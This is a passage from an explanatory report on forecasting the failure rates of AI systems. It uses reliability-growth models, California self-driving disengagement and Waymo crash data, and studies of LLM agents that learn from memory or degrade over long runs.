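A floor is a failure rate that further repairs of the same kind cannot lower. Some refund requests may be too ambiguous for any agent to settle, and the model may occasionally choose a wrong action at random. Repairs can also undo each other, as when a new line in the agent's instructions fixes one kind of refund and breaks another. This can have the same effect as forgetting in another version of Novikov's model, where the learner masters an unfamiliar situation with probability w each time it occurs and forgets a familiar one with probability u. The learner's success rate then levels off at w/(w + u), which is 98.9% when w is 0.9 and u is 0.01.

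Floors seem to be common in engineering tests. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, examined 14 data sets. In nine of them the failure rate fell quickly and then settled at a substantial level, and four showed no reliability growth. The period of growth typically included only six failures and lasted a quarter to a half of the test. An analyst who fitted a power law to that period alone would have forecast further improvement that did not occur.

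A floor is hard to see early because frequent, repairable faults cause most of the early failures. In the retailer's example, a floor of 0.2% would account for only 20 of the 400 failures. Throughout the first 10,000 runs, the curves with and without this floor differ by less than one expected failure. By run 100,000, which would take another six months to reach, the expected totals are about 1,674 failures with the floor and 1,600 without it. That gap is still less than two standard deviations. During those six months, the owner could believe that the agent's failure rate was falling toward 0.1%, when it would never go below 0.2%.

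The opposite mistake is to take a temporary plateau for a permanent floor. Novikov describes plateaus as periods when measured performance stops improving and later resumes, a pattern Bryan and Harter found among telegraph operators in 1899. If the retailer's engineers spend a month on other work, the failure rate will stay flat, and a curve fitted at the end of that month may have a floor that the failure rate drops below when they return.

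A list of faults can reveal a floor on the failure rate sooner than the curve does. The National Research Council describes a family of models that track each type of failure separately and distinguish those that engineers will correct from those they will leave alone because of cost or difficulty. If the retailer decides not to repair a fault that makes 0.2% of requests fail, the failure rate will have a floor of at least 0.2%, whatever the curve looks like.

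The retailer can use the same list to forecast how many runs will fail after the latest repairs. Suppose 24 of the last 1,000 runs failed, and 15 of those failures came from faults engineers have just repaired. If such repairs usually remove 80% of the failures they address, the next 1,000 runs should have about 12 failures. The council warns that these estimates are too optimistic if they ignore faults that have not yet appeared. The 80% usually comes from expert judgement or past projects, so the retailer should replace it with its own figure once it has checked how well some of its repairs worked.

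### Overdispersion

In a Poisson process, failures do not cluster more than the changing rate explains. If the fitted curve predicts 12 failures in a day, the count should have a variance of 12 and a standard deviation of about 3.5. Real counts often vary more than this, which statisticians call overdispersion. As with batches of test runs, one slow payment service can cause many failures at once. One failure can also cause others. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems made of several stages, in which a bad camera image can lead to a missed object and then to a wrong position on the map.

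The usual measure of overdispersion is Pearson's φ. For each day, we square the difference between the observed and expected counts and divide by the expected count. We then add up the results and divide by the number of days minus the number of fitted parameters. If the total over the retailer's 20 days is 54, φ is 54/18, or 3. A value near 1 is consistent with the Poisson assumption.

The quasi-Poisson method keeps the fitted curve and multiplies every standard error by √φ. If φ is 3, the standard error of the retailer's β grows from 0.03 to 0.05, and the 95% interval for β widens to 0.50 to 0.70. The run at which the agent reaches 0.1% could be anywhere from 4 million to 800 million. In the comparison of forms, the count at run 5,000 would vary by about 15 instead of 9, and the 24-failure gap between the power law and Musa-Okumoto would no longer be convincing. When Pan and his co-authors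 applied this correction to one company's driving record, an apparent downward trend became indistinguishable from no change.

The correction widens the interval but doesn't explain the clustering. If the extra variation comes from a few kinds of request, fitting a separate curve for each kind will explain more of it. Hong, Min and colleagues test for lasting differences between vehicles by multiplying each vehicle's failure rate by its own random factor, which they call a frailty term. A retailer with several shops could do the same for each shop.

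### Curves with bumps and jumps

All the forms above are smooth, and all but the Gompertz allow only steady improvement when applied to a falling failure rate. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) provides a large collection of curves for testing that assumption, made by training many standard machine-learning algorithms on increasing amounts of data and measuring their error rates. About 14% of the curves significantly violated at least one of two common expectations, that more data reduces errors and that the gains gradually shrink. Some error rates rose to a peak and then fell again, some got worse and did not recover, and some dropped suddenly after a long flat stretch.

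The number of irregular curves found depended on the spacing of the measurements. In an earlier database with a quarter as many points per curve, only about 8% of curves were irregular. A retailer that records only monthly totals could likewise miss a week in which a repair made the agent worse. The type of algorithm mattered even more. Only 1.5% of curves were irregular for decision trees, compared with 58% for one kind of support vector machine, so one system's curve is a poor guide to the shape of another's.

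Standard formulas fit such curves poorly. When Yan and colleagues fitted a power law with an adjustable floor, the typical squared error was more than ten times as large on curves that did not improve steadily as on curves that did. They measured this error on the same points they used to fit the formula, and extrapolation is normally harder. They also cite earlier findings that using fitted formulas to choose the best algorithm often works no better than picking the one with the best latest score.

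Early data can still predict later results when the forecaster has many finished examples. For *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) trained small image classifiers 23,788 times for up to 15 epochs, or passes through the training data. They gave a prediction program each run's settings and its measurements from the first five epochs. On settings the program had not seen, its predictions explained 92% to 99% of the variation in final accuracy. Runs that broke down numerically had no final accuracy, so the researchers forecast breakdown separately. When they applied the program to a different image collection, it still ranked runs fairly well but often misjudged their accuracy.

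The retailer is in a much weaker position because it has one unfinished record and no archive of thousands of similar agents with known final failure rates. Naik and colleagues also forecast only from epoch 5 to epoch 15, a threefold extension, whereas the power-law forecast for the refund agent extends the record 3,000-fold.

The retailer can test a curve by holding back the latest part of the record. It could fit each form to the first 5,000 runs, forecast the failures in the next 5,000, and compare the results with the assumption that the latest failure rate will continue. If a form cannot beat that assumption over 5,000 runs, the retailer has no reason to rely on it over millions. The test would also reveal bumps, such as a rise in failures after the agent takes on a new kind of refund. The National Research Council says that a system can appear to deteriorate like this when developers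 add functions or test it in harsher conditions, even though earlier repairs have worked.

The council accepts growth models for planning tests and, if their assumptions hold, for tracking current reliability. It does not support using them to predict when a system will reach a required level without first validating them comprehensively. It expects such validation would regularly show that the models fail to predict reliability beyond the very near future.

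Short forecasts depend much less on the choice of curve. For the retailer's next 5,000 runs, or ten days of business, the power law predicts 111 failures, the power law with a 0.2% floor predicts 112, and the exponential decline through the two failure rates predicts 94.

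## Self-driving records as a test of the method

The only way to test a reliability forecast is to wait and see what happens, and few AI systems have a public record long enough for this. Self-driving cars are the main exception. Companies have tested them on public roads for over a decade, and California requires those companies to report their failures and the miles they drove. Claims Journal (2020) called these figures the US public's only standardized measure of the technology. Enough time has now passed to compare the early trends with what happened to the cars and the companies.

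### What California's reports count

Since 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required companies that test self-driving cars to report their disengagements every year. A disengagement occurs when a safety driver takes control because the technology has failed or for another safety reason. Companies also report how far each car drove each month. Since December 2017 they have given the date of every disengagement instead of a monthly total, so statisticians can follow individual cars.

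A disengagement is like an employee stopping the refund agent before it issues a payment, and it depends partly on the judgement of the person supervising. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes takeovers that start when the car detects a problem from those that the driver starts without prompting. A nervous driver may take over when nothing is wrong, and an inattentive one may miss a dangerous moment that happens to end well. Like staff checking refunds, drivers are also likely to watch less closely once they trust the car, which lowers the recorded disengagement rate.

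The disengagement rate could also fall without any improvement in the driving. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that a company can expect fewer disengagements on highways than on crowded city streets, and that the threshold at which a car hands back control may change.

The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026) says disengagement reports are not designed for comparing companies. The reports leave out simulations, private roads, other states and, most importantly, commercial service under a deployment permit. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, reported 3.3 million California test miles for 2025, according to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog. By June 2026, its cars had driven 149.5 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. The DMV plans to replace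 disengagement reports with other measures, including hard braking, traffic violations and cars that get stuck during driverless operation.

### Four companies over two years

Hong and colleagues, who proposed the spline check described earlier, analysed the reports from December 2017 to November 2019. The journal version of their study appeared in 2022, with Jie Min as first author. They chose Waymo, General Motors' Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox because these companies tested extensively. Together, the four companies' 482 cars drove 4.3 million miles and had 479 disengagements.

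They assumed that all of a company's cars shared one underlying failure rate per mile, which could change over time, and multiplied it by each car's daily mileage to get the expected number of failures. They compared the Musa-Okumoto, Gompertz and Weibull forms with a spline. In the Weibull form, the expected total number of failures approaches a limit along a curve whose shape can be adjusted. They found no sign that some cars in a fleet were persistently worse than others.

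Among the three standard forms, Gompertz scored best for Waymo and Cruise, Weibull for Pony AI, and Musa-Okumoto for Zoox. The spline scored better than all three for every company except Zoox, by 13 AIC points for Waymo and 19 for Pony AI, so those companies' failure rates had bends that the standard forms missed.

Hong and colleagues concluded that three of the four companies had become more reliable. Cruise's rate fell from about 0.2 disengagements per 1,000 miles to 0.05, and Waymo's from nearly 0.1 to 0.05. Pony AI's fell from 10 to 0.1, but all its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove only about ten miles a day. Zoox's rate stayed at about 0.6.

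Waymo's rate may have risen before it fell. The parameters of its Gompertz curve imply a rate of about 0.08 at the start, 0.09 after eight months and just under 0.06 at the end. A Musa-Okumoto curve, which can only fall or stay level here, fitted almost equally well, so the data are not enough to tell whether the early rise was real.

### Why Waymo's trend disappeared

Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same records, which *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes as part of a public repository. They combined each company's cars into monthly totals and assumed that the failure rate per mile changed by a constant percentage each month. The intervals in this table follow from their corrected standard errors:

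| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Overdispersion (φ) | Monthly change in rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2,710,000 | 224 | 0.083 | 2.03 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 1,279,000 | 154 | 0.120 | 1.09 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 191,000 | 43 | 0.225 | 2.99 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 98,000 | 58 | 0.593 | 1.12 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

Waymo averaged about nine disengagements a month, and a φ of 2.03 implies a standard deviation of more than four instead of the Poisson value of three. With that much scatter, a few bad months near the start or good months near the end can tilt the fitted line without any lasting improvement. Correcting for this scatter raised the standard error of Waymo's slope from 0.011 to 0.016 and left the slope at −0.021. Without any real trend, a slope at least this far from zero would occur about 6% of the time under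 the Poisson assumption and about 19% of the time after the correction. The correction therefore reduced the evidence for improvement from borderline to weak.

Cruise's monthly counts had almost no extra scatter, so its result hardly changed. Pony AI's counts had more of it than Waymo's, but its slope was steep enough to remain clearly negative. However, that slope depends heavily on the two cars that produced all the early disengagements.

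Pan and colleagues recommend that Waymo's evaluators keep monitoring instead of reporting progress. Waymo may still have been improving, since its interval includes a 5% monthly fall, which would halve the failure rate in a little over a year. The extra scatter may come from changes in routes or the fleet, and some may come from fitting a steady trend to a rate that rose and then fell.

### How the forecasts did

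Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, tested short-range forecasts on 51 months of Waymo data. They used eight reliability-growth models to predict, after each of 528 disengagements, how many miles Waymo would drive before the next one. They had only monthly totals, so they placed the disengagements at random within each month. Most models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Musa-Okumoto had the least bias, and Goel-Okumoto was too optimistic.

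They then recalibrated each model, using its past errors to adjust its later forecasts. For example, if disengagements keep happening sooner than a model's median forecast, recalibration shortens its next forecast. This removed most of the bias for most models. The more accurate models then forecast a median distance of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. If the distances follow an exponential distribution, the average would be about 10,000 to 11,500 miles. This is consistent with the 11,017 miles per disengagement that The Robot Report, a trade publication, lists for Waymo in 2018.

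The slopes that Pan and colleagues found allow a longer test. This table extends each trend by 12 months and compares the result with the next year's reports, as given in Crowe (2021), *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*. The 2018–19 figures are the two-year totals minus the previous year's report.

| Miles per disengagement | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 – November 2018 | 11,017 | 5,205 |
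| December 2018 – November 2019 | about 13,200 | about 12,200 |
| Forecast for the next year | about 17,000 | about 29,000 |
| Reported for the next year | 29,945 | 28,520 |

The Cruise forecast was almost exactly right. The Waymo forecast was too low by a factor of 1.8, and even the steepest improvement in its 95% interval would have given only about 25,000 miles. Both forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change, so the trends contained useful information about the following year.

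This is a limited success. At about 30,000 miles per disengagement, a million miles of testing produces only about 33 events, so the reported figures are uncertain. The period also included the first Covid lockdowns, which reduced traffic. The test shows only that a trend in disengagements can predict later disengagements, which matter much less to the public than crashes.

### What happened to Cruise

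If Cruise's disengagement rate had kept falling by 7% a month, it would have reached about one per 600,000 miles by October 2023. Early that month, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without safety drivers, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi programme in December 2024.

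Even a perfect forecast of Cruise's disengagements would not have predicted this. A car without a safety driver cannot have a disengagement of the usual kind, because nobody is at the wheel to take over. The failure also required an unusual sequence of events, and part of the DMV's case concerned the company's conduct.

The absolute rates were no more informative. In the 2019–20 reports, Cruise and Waymo were within 5% of each other in miles per disengagement, but only Waymo went on to run a large commercial service.

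When the 2023 reports came out, The Robot Report listed six companies with permits to test without safety drivers. The list included Waymo and Zoox, which had shown no clear trend in the reanalysis, but not Cruise or Pony AI, which had both clearly improved. Anyone who had used the slopes to pick future driverless operators from these four would have picked the wrong two. However, four companies are far too few to suggest that rapid improvement leads to trouble, and permits depend on many other things.

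The suspension also shows why a curve for the whole state would be hard to interpret. California's driverless test mileage fell from 3.3 million miles in the 2023 reports to about 550,000 in the next year's, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Such a large change in which companies were testing, and how, could change the combined failure rate even if no company's cars became better or worse.

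### Waymo's crash record

Waymo now publishes crash rates for its driverless service, which by June 2026 had covered 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They also had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death.

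These are the company's own calculations, but other evidence is consistent with them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles by Waymo's researchers, which found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

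The size of the advantage depends on the comparison. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo applies a 32% correction for injury crashes that human drivers never report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three quarters. Clubic also reports that IIHS found Waymo's crash rate in Austin to be 4% higher than human drivers', so the overall average doesn't hold in every city.

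*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. The study found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the latest cars with modern driver-assistance systems. This is some evidence against critics who argue that comparing new, sensor-equipped cars with the average car on the road mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking.

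The definition of failure matters here as much as it does for refunds. Under a federal order, Waymo must report any physical contact with another vehicle, a person or property as a crash. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) counts 797 such reports in six months. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so if the reports cover a similar distance, the rate is about eight per million miles, or twelve times the injury-crash rate. The president of IIHS, quoted in the same article, considers the current crash reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

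Waymo's disengagement trend did not predict this record. The estimated fall was 2% a month and might have been zero, which is weak evidence about whether a car will injure people several years later. Waymo had the lowest disengagement rate of the four companies in the two-year study, which fits its later record, but Cruise had nearly caught up by 2020.

The crash record also shows little sign of a learning curve. An earlier study by Waymo's researchers found that the company's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the first 7.1 million miles. After 38 times as many miles, the reduction is 82%. The early miles make up less than 3% of the current total, too few to mask a large recent improvement. Waymo has expanded to new cities and its human benchmarks have changed, so its cars may have improved while their task became harder. On these figures alone, an analyst would forecast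 that the rate will stay roughly the same.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) looked for a trend across companies by dividing self-driving incidents in a public database by California test miles from December 2020 to November 2024. The rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, but a trend at least that strong would occur by chance 27% of the time. The average rate of 1.67 per million miles over 23.4 million miles implies only about 39 incidents, and some of them happened outside California, where the test miles weren't counted.

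### How many miles it takes to demonstrate safety

Deaths are rarer still. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), RAND's Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars must travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. US drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. Zhao and his co-authors cite the study's figure of about 5 billion miles to show a rate 20% lower than that of human drivers. At that lower rate, about 43 fatal events would occur over that distance.

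These distances seemed far out of reach in 2016, when Google cited 1.4 million miles of road tests to the US Congress. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver and was adding about 50 million a quarter. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million in early July and would reach 5 billion around 2050, or sooner if its fleet keeps growing.

Driving 275 million miles completes the demonstration only if nobody has died, and a single fatal event raises the requirement to about 435 million. Clubic reports that Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The calculation also assumes a constant fatality rate, but Waymo's miles come from several cities and from software that changed over time.

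Evidence from outside the road tests can change how many test miles are needed. Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor who starts out 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts out 10% confident would need 476 million. The method lets engineers count evidence such as a verified emergency-stop system, but the answer then depends heavily on how well they can justify their initial confidence.

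A new version of the car raises the same problem. In Zhao and colleagues' 2020 paper, the old version has completed the 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the new version needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed.

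## Whether an AI system improves by repeating a task

Waymo's advantage over human drivers barely changed while its mileage grew 38-fold, so a system's failure rate does not necessarily fall with use. The retailer's thousandth refund will go better than its first only if something carries over from the earlier refunds.

An AI system does not, by default, improve by repeating a task. A language model's output depends on the text in its context and on its weights, the billions of numbers that developers set during training. Developers normally freeze the weights before release. If the harness also starts each refund with a fresh context, an agent that processes refunds is as likely to repeat a mistake as it was to make it the first time. The failure rate can fall with use only if the system saves examples or notes, someone retrains the model, engineers make repairs, or staff learn which requests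 to give the agent.

### Saved examples and notes

The simplest addition is a store of past cases. *StreamBench* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2024) gave agents long series of tasks and told them after each answer only whether it was right. It used three inexpensive models of the time (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku) and never changed their weights. In one method, the agent saved every answer and whether it was right, while in another it saved only the correct answers. For each new task, the software retrieved a few similar cases and added them to the context. The table shows the three models' average success rate over each full series.

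| Type of task | Tasks in series | No memory | All answers saved | Only correct answers saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries (Spider) | 2,147 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 74.6% |
| Database queries (BIRD) | 1,534 | 29.6% | 32.0% | 35.3% |
| Python programming | 1,000 | 37.7% | 35.5% | 41.3% |
| Use of online tools | 750 | 61.4% | 64.3% | 71.3% |
| Medical diagnosis | 1,764 | 52.9% | 54.0% | 70.6% |
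| Questions across documents | 1,500 | 48.5% | 52.6% | 54.8% |

Across these and a seventh series, saving correct answers raised the success rate by 3.6 to 17.7 percentage points. When the three models took turns and shared one store of saved answers, their success rate at diagnosis reached 83.5%, though Wu and colleagues ran that version only once.

An average over a whole series of cases doesn't show when an agent stopped learning. Suppose an agent's success rate jumps from 53% to 71% after 100 cases and never improves again. Its running average will still climb from 67% at case 500 to 70% at case 1,764. An analyst who fitted a learning curve to the running average would forecast further gains, even though the agent stopped improving after case 100. The success rate within each block of, for example, 100 cases would show the plateau.

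Newer models also benefit from earlier tasks. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a series of 100 tasks in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. After each task, the agent saw an evaluator's feedback and could write or revise "skills", which are instructions it could consult later. The researchers also gave the agent each task with no history or skills from earlier tasks. They needed this comparison because the tasks get harder through the series, so the success rate could fall even while the agent is learning.

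Working through the series in order gave better results in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and field. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score across the five fields rose from 0.56 to 0.64 for GPT-5.3-Codex and from 0.55 to 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.7. The gains varied widely, with GPT-5.3-Codex improving by 0.235 in healthcare but only 0.005 in office work.

Written skills added little to the gain from keeping past work in context. In a comparison covering two models and three fields, the average score was 0.47 when the agent did each task separately, 0.57 when it kept its past work and feedback in context, and 0.57 when it also maintained skills. Skills helped more with repeatable procedures and strict output formats, while the full history often helped more with open-ended work. The weakest model, GPT-4o, wrote more skills than the others but reused them less.

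How fast an agent learns also depends on the software that manages its notes. The method in *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) has an agent attempt tasks, reflect on the results and edit its notes. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) also lets the agent revise the note-taking procedure, and reports higher accuracy on the practice tasks after 4.8 times fewer practice runs. If the retailer changed its note-taking software, it could no longer extrapolate from the old learning curve, even with the same model.

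### Whether the gains reach new tasks

An agent can improve during a series by learning something that is useful only in that series. In Guan and colleagues' healthcare series, GPT-5.3-Codex improved from 32% to 86% on questions with one short, exact answer. It may have learned more medicine, but it may also have learned how the evaluator wanted answers written. Learning the required format is a real gain for an agent that handles refunds, but it can make that gain only once.

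The series also made earlier lessons easy to reuse. Guan and colleagues chose and ordered the tasks so that skills would recur, and about 70% of eligible tasks needed at least one core skill that had come up before. Work at a refund desk is probably even more repetitive, so similar gains are plausible there. An agent doing varied office work would have less to reuse.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Score Enough?*, propose testing the memory on a separate set of tasks that the agent never learns from. If success on those tasks rises as the memory grows, the lessons are general. They also define two measures for the tasks an agent has already seen:

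- Backward transfer is the agent's accuracy on past tasks after a given number of further memory updates, minus its accuracy on them the first time.
- Forgetting is the best accuracy it reached on each past task during that period, minus its accuracy at the end.

Suppose the retailer's agent got 80 of 100 old requests right the first time. After another 500 requests, it gets 84 of the same 100 right, down from a peak of 92 in between. Backward transfer is then +4 percentage points and forgetting is 8 points, so the memory has helped overall but has lost some of the lessons it once held.

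Dong and colleagues found that many memory methods raised an agent's overall accuracy but also caused it to forget a great deal or get worse at earlier tasks. A retailer that tracks only its agent's overall success rate could fail to notice that the agent has become worse at a kind of refund it used to handle well. Rerunning a fixed set of old requests every week would reveal the decline.

### When stored experience does harm

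Saving wrong answers can cancel out the benefit of a memory. In the Python series, agents that saved every answer did worse than agents with no memory, even though each saved answer was marked right or wrong. The errors may not fully explain this, because a few correct examples that the researchers supplied in advance lowered the score even further, to 33.3%. But saving only correct answers beat saving everything in all seven series.

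Failures can still be useful when an agent turns them into general strategies. *ReasoningBank* (2025) reports consistent improvement from storing such strategies, drawn from both the agent's successes and its failures. This may work because of what the agent reads later. A note to check whether a customer paid partly in store credit is useful, while a copy of the refund that went wrong mostly shows the agent how to repeat the mistake.

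Wu and colleagues' agents learned from answers marked without error against the datasets' answer keys, whereas the retailer relies on its staff to mark its agent's work. If the agent gets 8% of split refunds wrong and staff miss half of those errors, about 4% of the split refunds saved as correct will be wrong. Because the software retrieves similar cases, it will show the agent these bad examples when the agent handles another split refund, the kind of request it gets wrong most often.

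An instruction that is correct for one family of tasks can make an agent worse at another. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) found this in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, where agents repaired code over 12 rounds in which the same families of tasks kept returning. When the researchers kept the same instructions but showed the agent only those learned from the relevant family, its average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816.

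Cheng and colleagues then repeated the comparison over 27 series in random order. The agent with separate memories scored 0.063 higher than one with a single shared memory and 0.055 higher than one that never updated its memory, so sharing a memory was slightly worse than never updating it. They also tested each proposed instruction by running code before storing it, and saw no harmful ones among the 63 they accepted. By the rule used earlier for failure-free runs, about one in 20 such instructions could still be harmful.

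### Retraining and repairs

A developer can use the logs to train the model further instead of keeping them as notes. This could make an improvement permanent without filling up the context. Wu and colleagues left further training out of their experiments because frequent updates to a large model take so much computing power. Guan and colleagues mention another obstacle, catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities while training on new tasks. Retraining also produces a new version, so any benefit arrives all at once, and when it arrives depends on the training schedule as well as the number of refunds.

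Reliability-growth models describe improvement that comes from engineers repairing faults. Agents that write their own notes automate part of this work, but rare faults slow their improvement too, because they cannot learn from a mistake that has not yet happened or that nobody has recognised.

### Getting worse within one long run

Keeping past work in context can also make an agent less reliable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models a list that matched words with numbers. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% chance of getting each turn right would have done so in 86% of runs.

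The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers to see what caused the decline. When the history contained no mistakes, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the researchers inserted more mistakes, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They attribute this to models being trained to continue a text in the most likely way, since after a page of wrong totals, another wrong total is likely.

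Larger models were just as vulnerable, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Many agents now reason this way, so self-conditioning may matter less for them than these experiments suggest. Removing the earlier answers from the context also helped, but asking models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem.

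Errors also cluster in realistic agent work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a benchmark on which agents were 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from the expected sequence of tool calls if their previous call had departed from it. It also cites a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of this gap is probably due to difficulty, since a confusing file can cause both the first failed edit and later ones.

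Accuracy can decline in the same way within a single long answer. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, asked five models to repeat one simple operation without tools, such as replacing every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet. As the strings got longer, the share of perfect answers fell faster on all 19 curves than the exponential decline expected if each step had the same, independent chance of error. Accuracy was high for short strings and then collapsed around a length that ranged from 7 to 344 steps, depending on the model and task.

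One model gives the chance of a perfect answer with N steps as exp(−β₀Nα^(N−1)), where β₀ is the basic error rate and α measures how quickly errors build up as the answer gets longer. If β₀ is 0.1% and α is 1.03, a 20-step answer has a 97% chance of being perfect and a 100-step answer has a 15% chance. With a constant error rate of 0.1%, the chances would be 98% and 90%. If α is 1.03, splitting the 100 steps into ten separate 10-step answers would give an 88% chance that all ten were perfect.

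Other formulas fitted the data about as well. The result also doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because the same curve would appear if every step became harder in a longer string. Either way, a retailer should not assume that an agent that can fill in ten refund forms in one answer can also fill in 300.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) examined which parts of a repetitive job fail first. A small model, Qwen3-8B, processed 400 records in a row. For each record, it had to add two numbers, update a counter and say whether it had seen the record's code before, much as a refund agent must notice that it has already refunded an order. Over 20 episodes, the model never got the counter wrong, and its errors in the sums rose little if at all. But it wrongly reported 39 new codes as repeats in the second half of the episodes, compared with one in the first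 half. It also missed a quarter of the repeats when the original record was 150 steps back.

The counter was also fragile, going wrong in all 20 episodes when Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record. In another test, he changed one of the model's earlier counts by ten, and the model carried the error forward every time. Showing it the correct count before each record corrected the count within two steps. Repeating the rules before every record was meant to help, but it led to mistakes about duplicates within 25 steps in every episode. These results come from one small model that did not reason before answering, but they support using a database to store facts the agent can look up, such as which orders have been refunded.

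Frequent fresh starts also have a drawback. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) points out that trimming the context can remove the agent's own earlier reasoning, which it may need to finish a long task. Performance also depends heavily on the harness. In *SRE-Marathon* (2026), agents looked after a computer system while faults accumulated. With the same model, Kimi K2.5, agents in two harnesses located a steady or rising share of the faults, while in another harness the share fell from 29% to 20%. Most agents filed many more incident reports as the faults built up but made few additional repairs.

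For separate, short requests like refunds, the retailer can avoid most of this decline by starting each one in a fresh context and adding only a few checked examples. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning and learning from examples may have the same cause, since in both cases the model continues the pattern in its context. That would explain why keeping past work helped Guan and colleagues' agents, which received feedback on every task, and hurt models that were given only their own uncorrected mistakes.

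### The dispute over learning on the job

Researchers disagree about whether any of this amounts to learning on the job. Wu and colleagues are optimistic, arguing that collecting simple right-or-wrong feedback can bring notable improvements without the expense of changing the weights. *ReasoningBank* calls its stored strategies a practical route to agents that keep learning throughout their use. On this view, a system can learn on the job even though its model's weights are frozen, much as a new employee improves by keeping good notes.

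Sinha and colleagues, however, contrast models with people, who usually get better at a task with practice. The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) reports that sustained learning is difficult for current systems. Each of its 120 professional tasks has five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next, which requires what it learned earlier. The best system passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks.

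Those scores are weaker evidence against learning than they seem. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reached would complete all five levels 24% of the time and clear 46% of all levels, which is close to the actual result. If the later levels are harder, a constant pass rate could mean that the agent was learning. To find out, researchers would need to make the same comparison Guan and colleagues made, with some agents attempting the later levels without any memory of the earlier ones.

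Guan and colleagues take a middle position, concluding that agents adapt during a series of tasks but struggle to turn experience into skills they can use elsewhere. The evidence fits this view best. Agents with feedback and a well-organised memory usually improve over the first hundred to two thousand tasks.

The size of the improvement is the main problem for a reliability forecast. In Wu and colleagues' seven series, saving correct answers removed between 6% and 38% of failures. The retailer needs to remove 95% to get from one failure in 50 to one in 1,000. Its agent also starts from a 98% success rate, so most of the answers it saved would show it how to do things it can already do. None of these experiments started that high, and a curve fitted to an agent that improves from 53% to 71% is little help in predicting the last two percentage points.

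### How users learn where a system works

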